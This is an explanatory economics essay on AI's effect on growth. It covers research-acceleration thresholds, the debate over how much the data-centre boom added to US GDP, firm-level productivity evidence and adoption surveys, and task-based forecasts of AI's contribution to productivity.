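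Productivity gains for researchers alone may also count for less than they appear to, because the condition holds experimental compute constant. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, the 15 per cent threshold for research as a whole becomes about 28 per cent for labour. His objection therefore matters more for the future than for the past. If part of AI's effect has come from leading Anthropic to buy more chips, that part disappears once the company can no longer buy more.

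Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the 9 per cent figure has increased recently, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Surveys and benchmarks suggest that AI systems are becoming more useful for discovering better algorithms. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growth in compute, which shortages of electricity or capital could slow.

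METR's report came out after this estimate, but it does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. At 9 per cent a point, the tenfold productivity gain Cotra inferred would take about 27 points, or a little under two years at 15 points a year. That is roughly how long companies have had coding agents. A rise in the gain from each point would be stronger evidence of a crossing, but detecting it would require productivity measurements for several successive models.

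### Scale-dependent methods at constant compute

Estimates of the return to research may be too high if they come from a period when training compute was growing, because some methods produce larger gains in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a much larger one. A company would record most of that gain if it enlarged its runs after discovering the method, but not if its compute stayed constant.

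Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for self-sustaining acceleration, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably compare their methods often. In his invented example of a yearly comparison, the gain is 3.3-fold at the newer, larger scale and 2.5-fold at the older one. If research input grew 3.2-fold in the same year, the return to research would fall from 1.03 to 0.79, and the required gain per ECI point would rise from about 15 to about 20 per cent.

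Calling that change "small" understates it when the current estimate is only 9 per cent, although comparisons every few months would reduce the change. The correction is much larger for estimates that cover a decade. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023, but only a 20-fold gain for someone whose compute had stayed at 10^16 operations. The logarithm of the smaller gain is little more than a third of the logarithm of the larger one, so using the smaller gain would reduce the estimated return to research to little more than a third of its value.

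Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed for the correction. Each company would train a smaller model with the newest methods and the previous year's compute, then calculate how much compute the previous year's methods would have needed to match it.

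## The American data-centre boom in the national accounts

By the autumn of 2026, American companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. That was roughly 2½ per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), a larger share than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s reached, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the growth in 2025 came from such spending, with estimates ranging from almost none to nearly all.

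### Demand and capacity

While a data centre is under construction, builders and equipment makers produce more, and GDP rises. This demand effect adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. A company that spends $10 billion on data centres in each of two years adds the same amount to GDP in both, so it adds nothing to growth in the second year.

A finished data centre also adds capacity. It performs computations that people pay for, which raises output for as long as its equipment works. Growth accounting measures this contribution by counting the use of all existing capital, whatever its age or origin. A server therefore counts as investment in GDP when a company buys it, and as capital in the growth accounts for years afterwards.

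In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, compare spending on new data centres with the sales they generate. They put the cost of setting up a modern rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including land, building and power supply. Renting it out for a year at cloud companies' advertised prices brings in $6.6 million to $10.1 million, and running it costs about $0.2 million. A rack rented without interruption would earn back its set-up cost in less than nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of about a year, and conclude that annual sales from new data centres could be about as large as the spending on them.

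That conclusion assumes full use and advertised prices, but large customers negotiate their own contracts. Not all sales add to GDP directly. Consumer chatbot subscriptions and exports do, but when a carmaker buys AI services, GDP includes the cars, and the services add to it only if they help the firm produce more. Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on how sales divide between the two kinds of customer.

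### How imports cancel

National accountants add up spending and then remove what foreigners produced:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $100 million, spending $60 million on servers from Taiwan and Mexico and $40 million on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes the foreign-made servers, not because imports reduce American production.

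Spending on imported chips adds almost nothing to GDP, but the capital stock still rises by the full $100 million, because an imported server adds as much capacity as a domestic one.

Timing complicates the calculation in any one quarter. If the servers arrive in March and the company installs them in April, they count as inventories in between, and GDP is right in both quarters. But anyone who subtracts computer imports from computer investment will find a large negative number in the first quarter and a large positive one in the second. In early 2025, computer imports grew at an annualised rate of 236 per cent and computer investment at 104 per cent, so estimates for that quarter are especially doubtful. (An annualised rate is the growth over a year if the quarter's pace continued.)

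The example also treats the whole price of a server as foreign production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and Asian companies make them, so part of the price pays for American work. GDP includes that income only if the accounts record it as an export, and Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of it.

### Estimates from 92 per cent to "basically zero"

In September 2025 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software had supplied 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of the year. Without it, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Furman added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, perhaps making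 up half of the loss. Many people who repeated the figure left out this caveat.

The share was high partly because his calculation included imported equipment and partly because growth was low. GDP shrank at an annualised rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 per cent in the second, an average of 1.6 per cent. A contribution of 1.5 percentage points would be 94 per cent of that average, but only 35 per cent of the third quarter's 4.3 per cent growth.

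In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a broader list of investment that included R&D and data-centre buildings. They attributed 39 per cent of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025 to these categories, as Gizmodo reports. Much of this investment would have happened without AI, since it includes ordinary business software and research in fields such as medicine.

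After subtracting computer imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters. The third-quarter contribution was less than 5 per cent of growth, compared with the St. Louis figure of 39 per cent. They put the average share for the nine months at around 20 per cent, although their rounded figures imply about 15. An economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics reached a similar result, attributing 0.3 of 2.5 points of growth to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune (2026).

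Goldman Sachs's estimate was lower still. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 and, in an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware, complained of "a lot of misreporting". According to Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, Goldman thought imports had entirely offset the investment. Morningstar itself estimates that the contribution was 0.4 percentage points as officially measured, and 0.6 after correcting for spending that the official figures miss.

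Goldman itself had concluded in September 2025 that AI had added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, of which the official statistics had counted only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025). It started from company revenues and removed price increases, foreign production and imported inputs. Carpinelli and colleagues mention one possible cause of the gap, which is that statisticians count some AI servers as materials that firms use up within the year. In the example above, this would leave the $60 million out of investment while still subtracting it as imports, so GDP would appear to fall by $20 million when it had risen by $40 million.

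The accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*), so every estimate depends on which categories the economist includes. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, includes software, data centres, power facilities and computers. A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers make up one per cent of GDP and grow at an annualised rate of 60 per cent, they contribute 0.6 percentage points.

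Some imported computers go to households and count as consumption, so Soto and colleagues subtract only part of computer imports. The proportion they subtract is the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. Businesses probably buy a larger share of computers than that, so the method may subtract too little. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that the method gives a contribution to GDP growth of 0.14 points for the last quarter of 2025, after subtracting 0.61 for imports, and 0.73 of 2.1 points for the first quarter of 2026.

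| Source | Period | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, September 2025 | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | Third quarter of 2025 | Not stated in the reported figure | 39% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Morningstar | 2025 | Yes | 0.4 points, or 0.6 corrected |
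| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025, first of 2026 | Partly | 0.14 and 0.73 points |

Data-centre investment most likely added a few tenths of a percentage point directly to US GDP growth in 2025. That is large for a single kind of investment, but well under half of the year's growth. The quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend.

### Furman's simulation

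In November 2026 Furman tried to estimate what the rest of the economy would have done without the boom, which none of these calculations covers. He used FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting and policy analysis. He counted only spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 per cent of it went on imports. The import share was close to 90 per cent for computers and about 10 per cent for construction.

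In the simulation, the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by that quarter and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Domestic production supplied 25 per cent of the equipment and construction, which together equalled 1.3 per cent of GDP. That direct contribution is also about 0.3 per cent of GDP, so the model's indirect effects roughly cancelled out. For example, workers on the projects spent their wages, while higher interest rates discouraged home building. The result depends heavily on the import share. Domestic production would have supplied about 0.5 per cent of GDP if 60 per cent of the equipment and construction had been imported, and 0.2 per cent if 85 per cent had been. Furman thinks the true share may be above 75 per cent.

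The 0.3 per cent is the increase in the level of GDP after more than two years of extra spending, or between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. That is much closer to Goldman's estimate than to Furman's earlier figure of 92 per cent. His later figure is much lower because he subtracted imports, counted only above-trend spending and allowed for the response of the rest of the economy.

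Rising share prices had about as much effect as the building boom. Seven companies account for roughly two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including these gains raised the effect on GDP to about 0.6 per cent and the effect on unemployment to 0.3 points. If the building boom and the share gains both disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

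In *What If?*, Furman warns that FRB/US tends to produce small responses and handles supply chains and the financial system poorly. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gain from the new data centres or from firms that use AI, so it estimates only the demand effect.

### Less investment elsewhere

McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that American investment in data centres tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, and technology investment as a whole grew 50 per cent. But total productive investment by private companies stayed flat relative to GDP, because many other kinds of investment fell.

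Furman's more recent figures show business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982. McKinsey's figures end in 2025, and spending on computers kept rising afterwards, so both sets of figures may be right. But Furman also finds that investment fell elsewhere. Private investment other than in computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Adjusted for costs, spending on factory construction fell 22 per cent in a year, and spending on offices and warehouses 13 per cent.

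Data centres may be crowding out some other projects by competing with them for electricians, power equipment and loans. The timing alone cannot prove this, because factory building might have fallen anyway after its subsidised boom earlier in the decade, and demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic.

Real capital can also grow while the share of spending stays flat, if a dollar buys more computing each year. But a chip wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a factory, so spending on chips instead of factories leaves less capital in place a decade later.

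### The split between capital and TFP

The most detailed official source on the capacity effect is an account that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compile together. It divides the growth of the whole economy among capital, labour and TFP.

| Contribution to annual growth | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| – computer hardware | 0.13 | 0.04 |
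| – software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| – R&D | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Output growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |

*Percentage points a year. Source: BEA (2026). Indented rows are part of capital, and figures may not add up because of rounding.*

Growth was faster after 2021 entirely because of labour, as people returned to work after the pandemic. Computer hardware contributed less than a third as much as before. The account ends in 2024, and Furman dates the start of the extra spending to the middle of that year, so the account covers little of the boom's largest purchases. The growing contributions of software and R&D could include some effect of AI development, but neither category shows it separately.

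According to Indeed Hiring Lab, BLS figures for private non-farm businesses in 2025 show that capital spending, including spending on AI, supported labour productivity while efficiency gains slowed. A comparison with 2024 gives a less favourable picture of capital.

| Growth, per cent | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| From capital deepening | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| From TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
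| Remainder, mainly labour quality | 0.4 | 0.5 |

*The capital figures follow from the index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Output per hour for 2024 comes from Ferreira (2026), in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*, and covers a slightly different group of businesses.*

TFP accounts for most of the slowdown, but capital deepening also contributed a little less in 2025 than in 2024. The boom had not visibly raised growth in capital per hour across the economy, which fits the evidence of weaker investment elsewhere.

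Growth accounting counts new data centres as contributing to output before anyone knows whether they are useful. Suppose companies buy extra equipment worth 1.3 per cent of GDP, and each dollar must earn 41 cents a year, with 35 cents covering depreciation and 6 cents as a return. The equipment's estimated contribution is then about 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. If it stood idle, output would not rise, so measured TFP would fall by about 0.5 per cent. The St. Louis Fed (2026) accordingly describes the effect of data centres on TFP as uncertain.

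The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly TFP series, developed by Fernald, that is meant to correct for idle capacity. It uses changes in hours per worker to estimate how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, since firms that need more output tend to lengthen shifts, run machines longer and ask for more effort. If TFP grows 1.5 per cent in a year when utilisation rises 0.6 per cent, the adjusted figure is 0.9 per cent. The method works better for a car factory than for a data centre, which can go from half to full load without anyone working longer.

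Revisions to productivity estimates are often as large as the effects in dispute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of TFP growth in private businesses in 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent after receiving new data on output and hours. The San Francisco series uses the same kinds of data, so it changes too. Revisions to quarterly labour productivity are much larger. Ferreira reports that estimated annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 fell from an initial 2.8 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

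### Had the gains begun by early 2026?

In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He based his case on revised job figures. Official statisticians had just reduced their estimate of the jobs created in 2025, while output had apparently kept growing well, so fewer workers had produced that output than previously thought. He thought the country was leaving the early, investment-heavy phase of the J-curve.

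The output figures also came down in March. Ferreira puts productivity growth at 2.1 per cent for 2025, well below Brynjolfsson's estimate and below the 3.0 per cent of 2024. Moreover, the J-curve predicts faster growth in measured TFP once unrecorded investment slows, but companies were still rapidly increasing their spending on AI.

Federal Reserve staff published a broader reply, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), most of which they completed in June 2026. They found that AI had so far affected national productivity only slightly. Growth had improved in recent years, but mostly before generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code) could have caused it. Adoption was growing quickly, but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. They nonetheless think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

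Comparisons between industries are consistent with this. Between 2021 and 2024, TFP grew faster than the national average in nine of the 11 industries that used AI most, according to BEA, which does not claim AI was the cause. Soto and colleagues also find faster labour productivity growth in the sectors most exposed to AI. However, the trends in more and less exposed sectors have stayed fairly steady, whereas an AI effect should widen the gap between them.

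More recent figures help Brynjolfsson's case. On 8 December 2026 the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised its estimate of annualised growth in output per hour for the third quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. Still, one quarter is weak evidence. In March 2026 the official figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2 per cent, but revisions have since lowered it, and early estimates for the next two quarters were only 1.8 and 0.8 per cent. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew 2.4 per cent.

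American productivity has grown 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Brynjolfsson is therefore well placed to win his bet with Gordon that growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year over the decade, since it now has to average only about 0.8 per cent for the remaining years. But the decade began almost three years before ChatGPT was released, so a win would not show that AI was responsible.

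Furman takes a middle position. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The official figures up to mid-2026 fit his view and the Fed staff's better than they fit a clear take-off in productivity.

### Measuring chips, models and free use

Chip prices are hard to measure because the quality of the chips changes so fast. Soto and colleagues show that the price of leading AI chips has fallen steeply relative to their speed, but memory has become much more expensive, so part of the increase in spending on servers bought no extra computing. As with imported computers, if statisticians miss a fall in the price of imported chips, GDP growth does not change, but they attribute too little of it to capital deepening and too much to TFP. If they miss 10 percentage points of price decline a year and the chips earn 0.5 per cent of national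 income, they overstate TFP growth by 0.05 percentage points. If the chips earn 2 per cent, they overstate it by 0.2 points, a quarter of all TFP growth in 2025.

Society's gain from the hardware depends most on how long it lasts. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). New chips can make the equipment obsolete within a few years, and constant heat may make it fail sooner. Carpinelli and colleagues add that companies can extend the useful lives of older chips by moving them to less demanding work.

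Suppose companies invest $100 billion a year in chips, indefinitely, and need a return of 6 per cent after depreciation.

| Yearly depreciation | Stock of chips | Yearly earnings | Left after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $500 billion | $130 billion | $30 billion |
| 35% | $286 billion | $117 billion | $17 billion |

Faster depreciation reduces yearly earnings by only a tenth, but it reduces the earnings left after replacing worn-out chips by more than 40 per cent. GDP is a gross measure, so it counts both replacements and additions as production. An economy that invests more in short-lived equipment can therefore have healthy GDP growth while the income available to spend grows more slowly.

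Trained models are assets too, but their treatment in the national accounts depends on how companies report the cost of training them. If an AI company rents $1 billion of computing from a domestic cloud provider to train a model and reports the cost as R&D, investment and GDP both rise by $1 billion. If it reports the cost as an ordinary running expense, the computing counts as an input to the AI company's output, and GDP rises only when the company sells something. National accountants generally value R&D at cost, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A company that matches last year's model for a third of the cost therefore appears to have invested a third as much, unless statisticians adjust the price index for the improvement.

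Free AI tools cause different errors in the national accounts when used at home and at work. By August 2025, 55 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of workers used generative AI, according to Rubinton and Patro. A free chatbot, like a free map, adds little to GDP when it helps someone plan a holiday. An accountant who uses one to finish more tax returns raises measured output, but the accounts record no additional input because the firm pays nothing for the chatbot. The gain therefore appears as TFP, even though it depends on data centres that AI companies paid for.

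## Firms that invested in AI and their productivity

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) finds that the American companies that hired AI specialists fastest between 2018 and 2024 also raised their productivity faster than others. Comparing companies avoids some problems of national totals, because firms in the same industry go through the same recessions whether or not they invest in AI. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and 89 per cent said that AI had not affected productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

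### Counting AI workers

Company accounts rarely show spending on AI separately, so Babina and colleagues measured AI investment by the share of a firm's employees who had AI skills, from machine learning to generative AI and agents. They collected 15 years of data on listed American firms. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) had earlier identified such workers by the skills listed in their résumés. This kind of measure identifies companies that build AI systems with their own staff, but misses a company that buys every employee a chatbot subscription and hires no specialists.

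Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that when the growth in a firm's share of AI workers was one standard deviation higher, its sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more over the six years and its TFP 7.5 points more, or roughly one point a year for each. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one firm in six is at least one standard deviation above the average.

The gain in TFP is larger than the gain in sales per worker. In the standard growth equation, this can happen only if capital per worker grew more slowly at the investing firms, by about 4 points over six years if capital's share of income is 0.3. The calculation is rough because the two estimates may define output differently, but it gives no sign that extra equipment produced the gain.

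Babina and colleagues' 2024 study, which covered 2010 to 2018, found that firms investing in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products, but did not become more productive. One reason may be that the gains build up over several years, as Babina explains in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*. Because of this delay, much of the productivity gain by 2024 probably came from machine-learning systems older than ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of the value of recent chatbots and coding agents.

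*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites research by Marioni, Rincon-Aznar and Venturini on 15 EU countries, where firms that patented AI inventions were already becoming more productive between 2011 and 2019. Patents measure the invention of AI rather than its use, and Babina warns that data on the two can lead to different conclusions.

### Reverse causation

Productive firms may be better able to afford AI specialists. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with higher output per worker were more likely to use AI, even after allowing for industry, size and pay. Simply comparing firms that use AI with those that don't would therefore exaggerate AI's effect on productivity.

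Babina and colleagues checked whether the firms that invested in AI had already been improving faster than others, but this did not explain the result. Neither did acquisitions, which can suddenly change a firm's sales and workforce, or offshoring, which can change the number and mix of its employees. Industry-specific shocks and the pandemic did not explain it either.

These checks make reverse causation less likely but do not rule it out. A company that expects a new product to sell well might hire AI staff in advance, and its productivity would rise after the hiring with no earlier trend to reveal the cause. To address this, the 2024 study used firms' existing recruitment links with universities strong in AI research. Firms with such links could hire AI graduates more easily when demand for them took off, regardless of the firms' own prospects. The method fails if those links also helped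 the firms in other ways.

In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers randomly selected some of 515 fast-growing startups and told them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the others, many of them in product development. Because the selection was random, the startups' earlier success cannot explain the difference. However, the result may not hold for large listed companies with established procedures.

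### Organisation capital

Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organisation capital, a kind of intangible capital made up of the durable knowledge built into a firm's systems and procedures. For example, a bank's AI team might turn the experience of its loan officers into a system that every branch can use. Based on job descriptions, the researchers classified 58 per cent of AI jobs as building organisation capital, compared with 31 per cent of other jobs. Only AI jobs of this kind drove the productivity gains.

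On this explanation, much of the 7.5-point gain in TFP is a return on investment that the accounts leave out. If organisation capital earned a fifth of a firm's income, the firm's stock of it would have to grow about 38 points more than other firms' stocks over six years to explain the whole gain. Babina also finds larger gains at firms that began with less organisation capital, as one would expect if it has diminishing returns. However, job descriptions show what firms hired people to do, but not how much useful knowledge they created.

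### Revenue-based productivity

Listed companies report their sales in dollars, seldom in units. Economists can correct for average price changes in an industry, but usually do not know what each firm charges. The TFP they calculate is then revenue-based:

growth of revenue-based TFP ≈ growth of efficiency + growth of the firm's price relative to its industry

A furniture maker that sells 1,000 tables at $500 might use AI to aim its advertising at richer customers and raise the price to $525. With the same staff and materials, its revenue-based TFP rises 5 per cent, although it makes no more tables. Another firm might use AI to make 1,050 tables from the same inputs, while competition forces its price down to $476. It is 5 per cent more efficient, but its revenue and revenue-based TFP have hardly changed.

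Measured productivity can therefore overstate the efficiency of firms with market power and understate that of firms facing strong competition. A higher price may also reflect a better product, which is a real improvement. Separating these effects requires data on prices and product quality. The problem is serious for AI because firms often use it to develop products and win customers, the activities most likely to affect what they can charge.

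### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia to survey executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked executives how they thought AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years. Executives could choose no impact, a rise of less or more than 5 per cent, or a fall of less or more than 5 per cent. The researchers counted small changes as 2.5 per cent and large ones as 7.5 per cent, which gave an average gain of 0.29 per cent over the three years.

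This method could understate large gains at a few firms. If AI raised productivity by 50 per cent at one firm in a hundred, this would add 0.5 percentage points to the true average but only 0.075 to the survey's. Executives may also have chosen "no impact" when gains were too small to notice.

Still, small effects are plausible given how little people used AI. The executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week, and American employees for about 1.8 hours. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that gains on individual tasks range from modest to more than 50 per cent. Someone who became 50 per cent more productive for 1.8 hours would do an extra 0.9 hours' worth of work, or about 2 per cent of a 40-hour week. Even that gain would not raise the firm's sales if the work then had to wait for someone else.

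In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found somewhat larger effects. With the Atlanta and Richmond Feds and Duke University, they surveyed 734 US financial executives in late 2025. According to the *AI Survey Appendix*, the median firm had 118 employees and annual revenue of $46 million, and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

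The executives estimated how much using AI had changed their firm's revenue, employment and output per worker. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied productivity gain of 0.6 per cent for 2025, but their direct estimates of the gain in output per worker averaged 1.8 per cent. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags behind improvements in the work, partly because the executives' forecasts for 2026 also imply a gain of about 1.8 per cent. But both 1.8 per cent figures come from the same executives, so optimism could explain them.

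They also split the implied gain between capital deepening and revenue-based TFP, using the standard growth equation. Capital deepening accounted for only about 15 per cent of the gain, or less than 0.3 percentage points of the 1.8 per cent expected for 2026. In the American revival after 1995, by contrast, growth in IT capital accounted for about half of the acceleration.

One reason is that most firms rent AI. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65 per cent of AI spending at small firms and 54 per cent at large ones. The chips belong to cloud companies, so capital's contribution can be small at the typical firm using AI and still be large in the country as a whole.

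The remaining 85 per cent includes changes in prices and purchased inputs as well as efficiency. Subscriptions probably matter little, since $35,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of $46 million. Prices could matter more. Firms that said they invested in AI to improve products or reach customers expected productivity gains in 2026 that were a little over one percentage point higher for each motive. Baslandze and colleagues found no reliable link between expected gains and wanting to reduce labour costs.

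Some evidence points to a larger role for capital. *From the firm- to the application-level* cites results from European Investment Bank survey data matched to firms' accounts, in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 per cent through capital deepening. The gains were concentrated in large firms, which are more likely to buy hardware and build their own systems.

### How many firms use AI

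Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what counts as use.

| Firms and definition | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses, in producing goods or services | October 2025 | 10% |
| American businesses, in any business function | April 2026 | 19.8% |
| American businesses with at least 250 employees, in any function | March 2026 | 35.3% |
| American firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, any listed technology | November 2025 | 78% |
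| S&P 500 companies, in production or deeply integrated | 2025 | 21% |
| S&P 500 companies, deeply integrated only | 2025 | 11% |

*The first three rows are Census Bureau figures cited by Yu and colleagues, who also estimated the last two.*

The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the rise from 10 to 19.8 per cent does not mean that adoption doubled in six months. Yotzov and colleagues included robotics and self-driving vehicles in their list of technologies, as well as language models. Having the tools is also different from using them well. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports executives' view that most companies had not worked out what to do after giving staff access.

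Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score how deeply large companies used AI, based on the passages about AI in their annual reports. Scores ranged from 1, for no sign of use, to 5, for AI at the core of the business. The researchers found no significant link between a company's score and its revenue per employee. Profit margins followed a J-curve, lower at partial adoption and higher at deep adoption, but they do not claim that AI caused this.

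Their result is in tension with that of Babina and colleagues but does not refute it. Only about 55 companies had deeply integrated AI by 2025, and about two-thirds of them were technology firms, which leaves few companies in other industries where an effect could be detected. Annual reports may also be a less accurate measure of AI use than hiring records.

### From firms to the national figure

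National productivity can barely change even when a few firms make large gains. Each group of firms contributes roughly its share of output multiplied by its productivity gain to national growth. The hypothetical economy below resembles the one Yotzov and colleagues surveyed.

| Group | Share of firms | Share of output | Productivity gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive AI users | 10% | 15% | 3% |
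| Other AI users | 60% | 65% | 0 |
| Non-users | 30% | 20% | 0 |

In a survey, 70 per cent of firms would report using AI, 90 per cent would report no effect, and the average gain would be about 0.3 per cent. The intensive users would improve by an extra percentage point a year, as in Babina and colleagues' results. National productivity would rise by 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 per cent over three years, or 0.15 points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised TFP growth for 2024 by more than that. If the other users achieved the same gain, the national effect would be 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 per cent, or 0.8 points a year, which would be much easier to detect.

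This addition assumes that one firm's gain does not come at another's expense, but investing firms may take customers from their rivals. In the same economy, with total output fixed at 100, the intensive users' sales could rise from 15 to 15.45 while everyone else's fell from 85 to 84.55. If no firm changed its workforce, sales per worker would rise 3 per cent at the intensive users and fall about 0.5 per cent at the others. A comparison between firms would show a 3.5-point gain from AI, although the country produced no more than before.

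Comparisons between firms can also understate the national benefit. Rivals may copy a successful use of AI, and customers may gain from lower prices. If a highly productive firm hires people from a less productive one, national productivity rises even if neither firm improves. Surveys of existing companies miss new firms built around AI, as Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge.

When a firm takes sales from a competitor in the same industry, the industry's total sales do not change. In the 2024 study, industries that invested more in AI grew faster, which suggests that the investing firms did not just take sales from competitors. But those industries also became more concentrated, so market power may have increased.

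Syverson (2026) applied a similar test to productivity across the American economy. He multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked and compared the result for 2019–25 with that for 2007–19. Sectors where more firms used AI had improved more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail largely accounts for the weakness, because its productivity accelerated despite little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it does not fit.

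## Forecasts of AI's effect on growth, from small gains to explosive growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from an addition of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth of 30 per cent a year or more. AI has so far had too little measurable effect on national productivity to rule out many of these forecasts. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how quickly machines will take over work and whether the work left to people will hold back the rest of the economy.

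### Adding up savings task by task

The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He divided the economy's work into tasks and applied Hulten's theorem, which implies that a fall in a task's cost raises TFP by roughly the percentage fall multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 per cent of GDP and software cuts its cost by a quarter, TFP rises by about 0.5 per cent.

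Acemoglu estimated that AI could speed up tasks worth 19.9 per cent of GDP. He assumed that using it would be profitable for 23 per cent of these tasks within ten years, which leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent of GDP. Experiments suggested that AI cuts labour costs on such tasks by about 27 per cent. Labour makes up 57 per cent of the tasks' total cost, so total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4 per cent. The gain in total factor productivity is then 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.7 per cent over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

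Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of this where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
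| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

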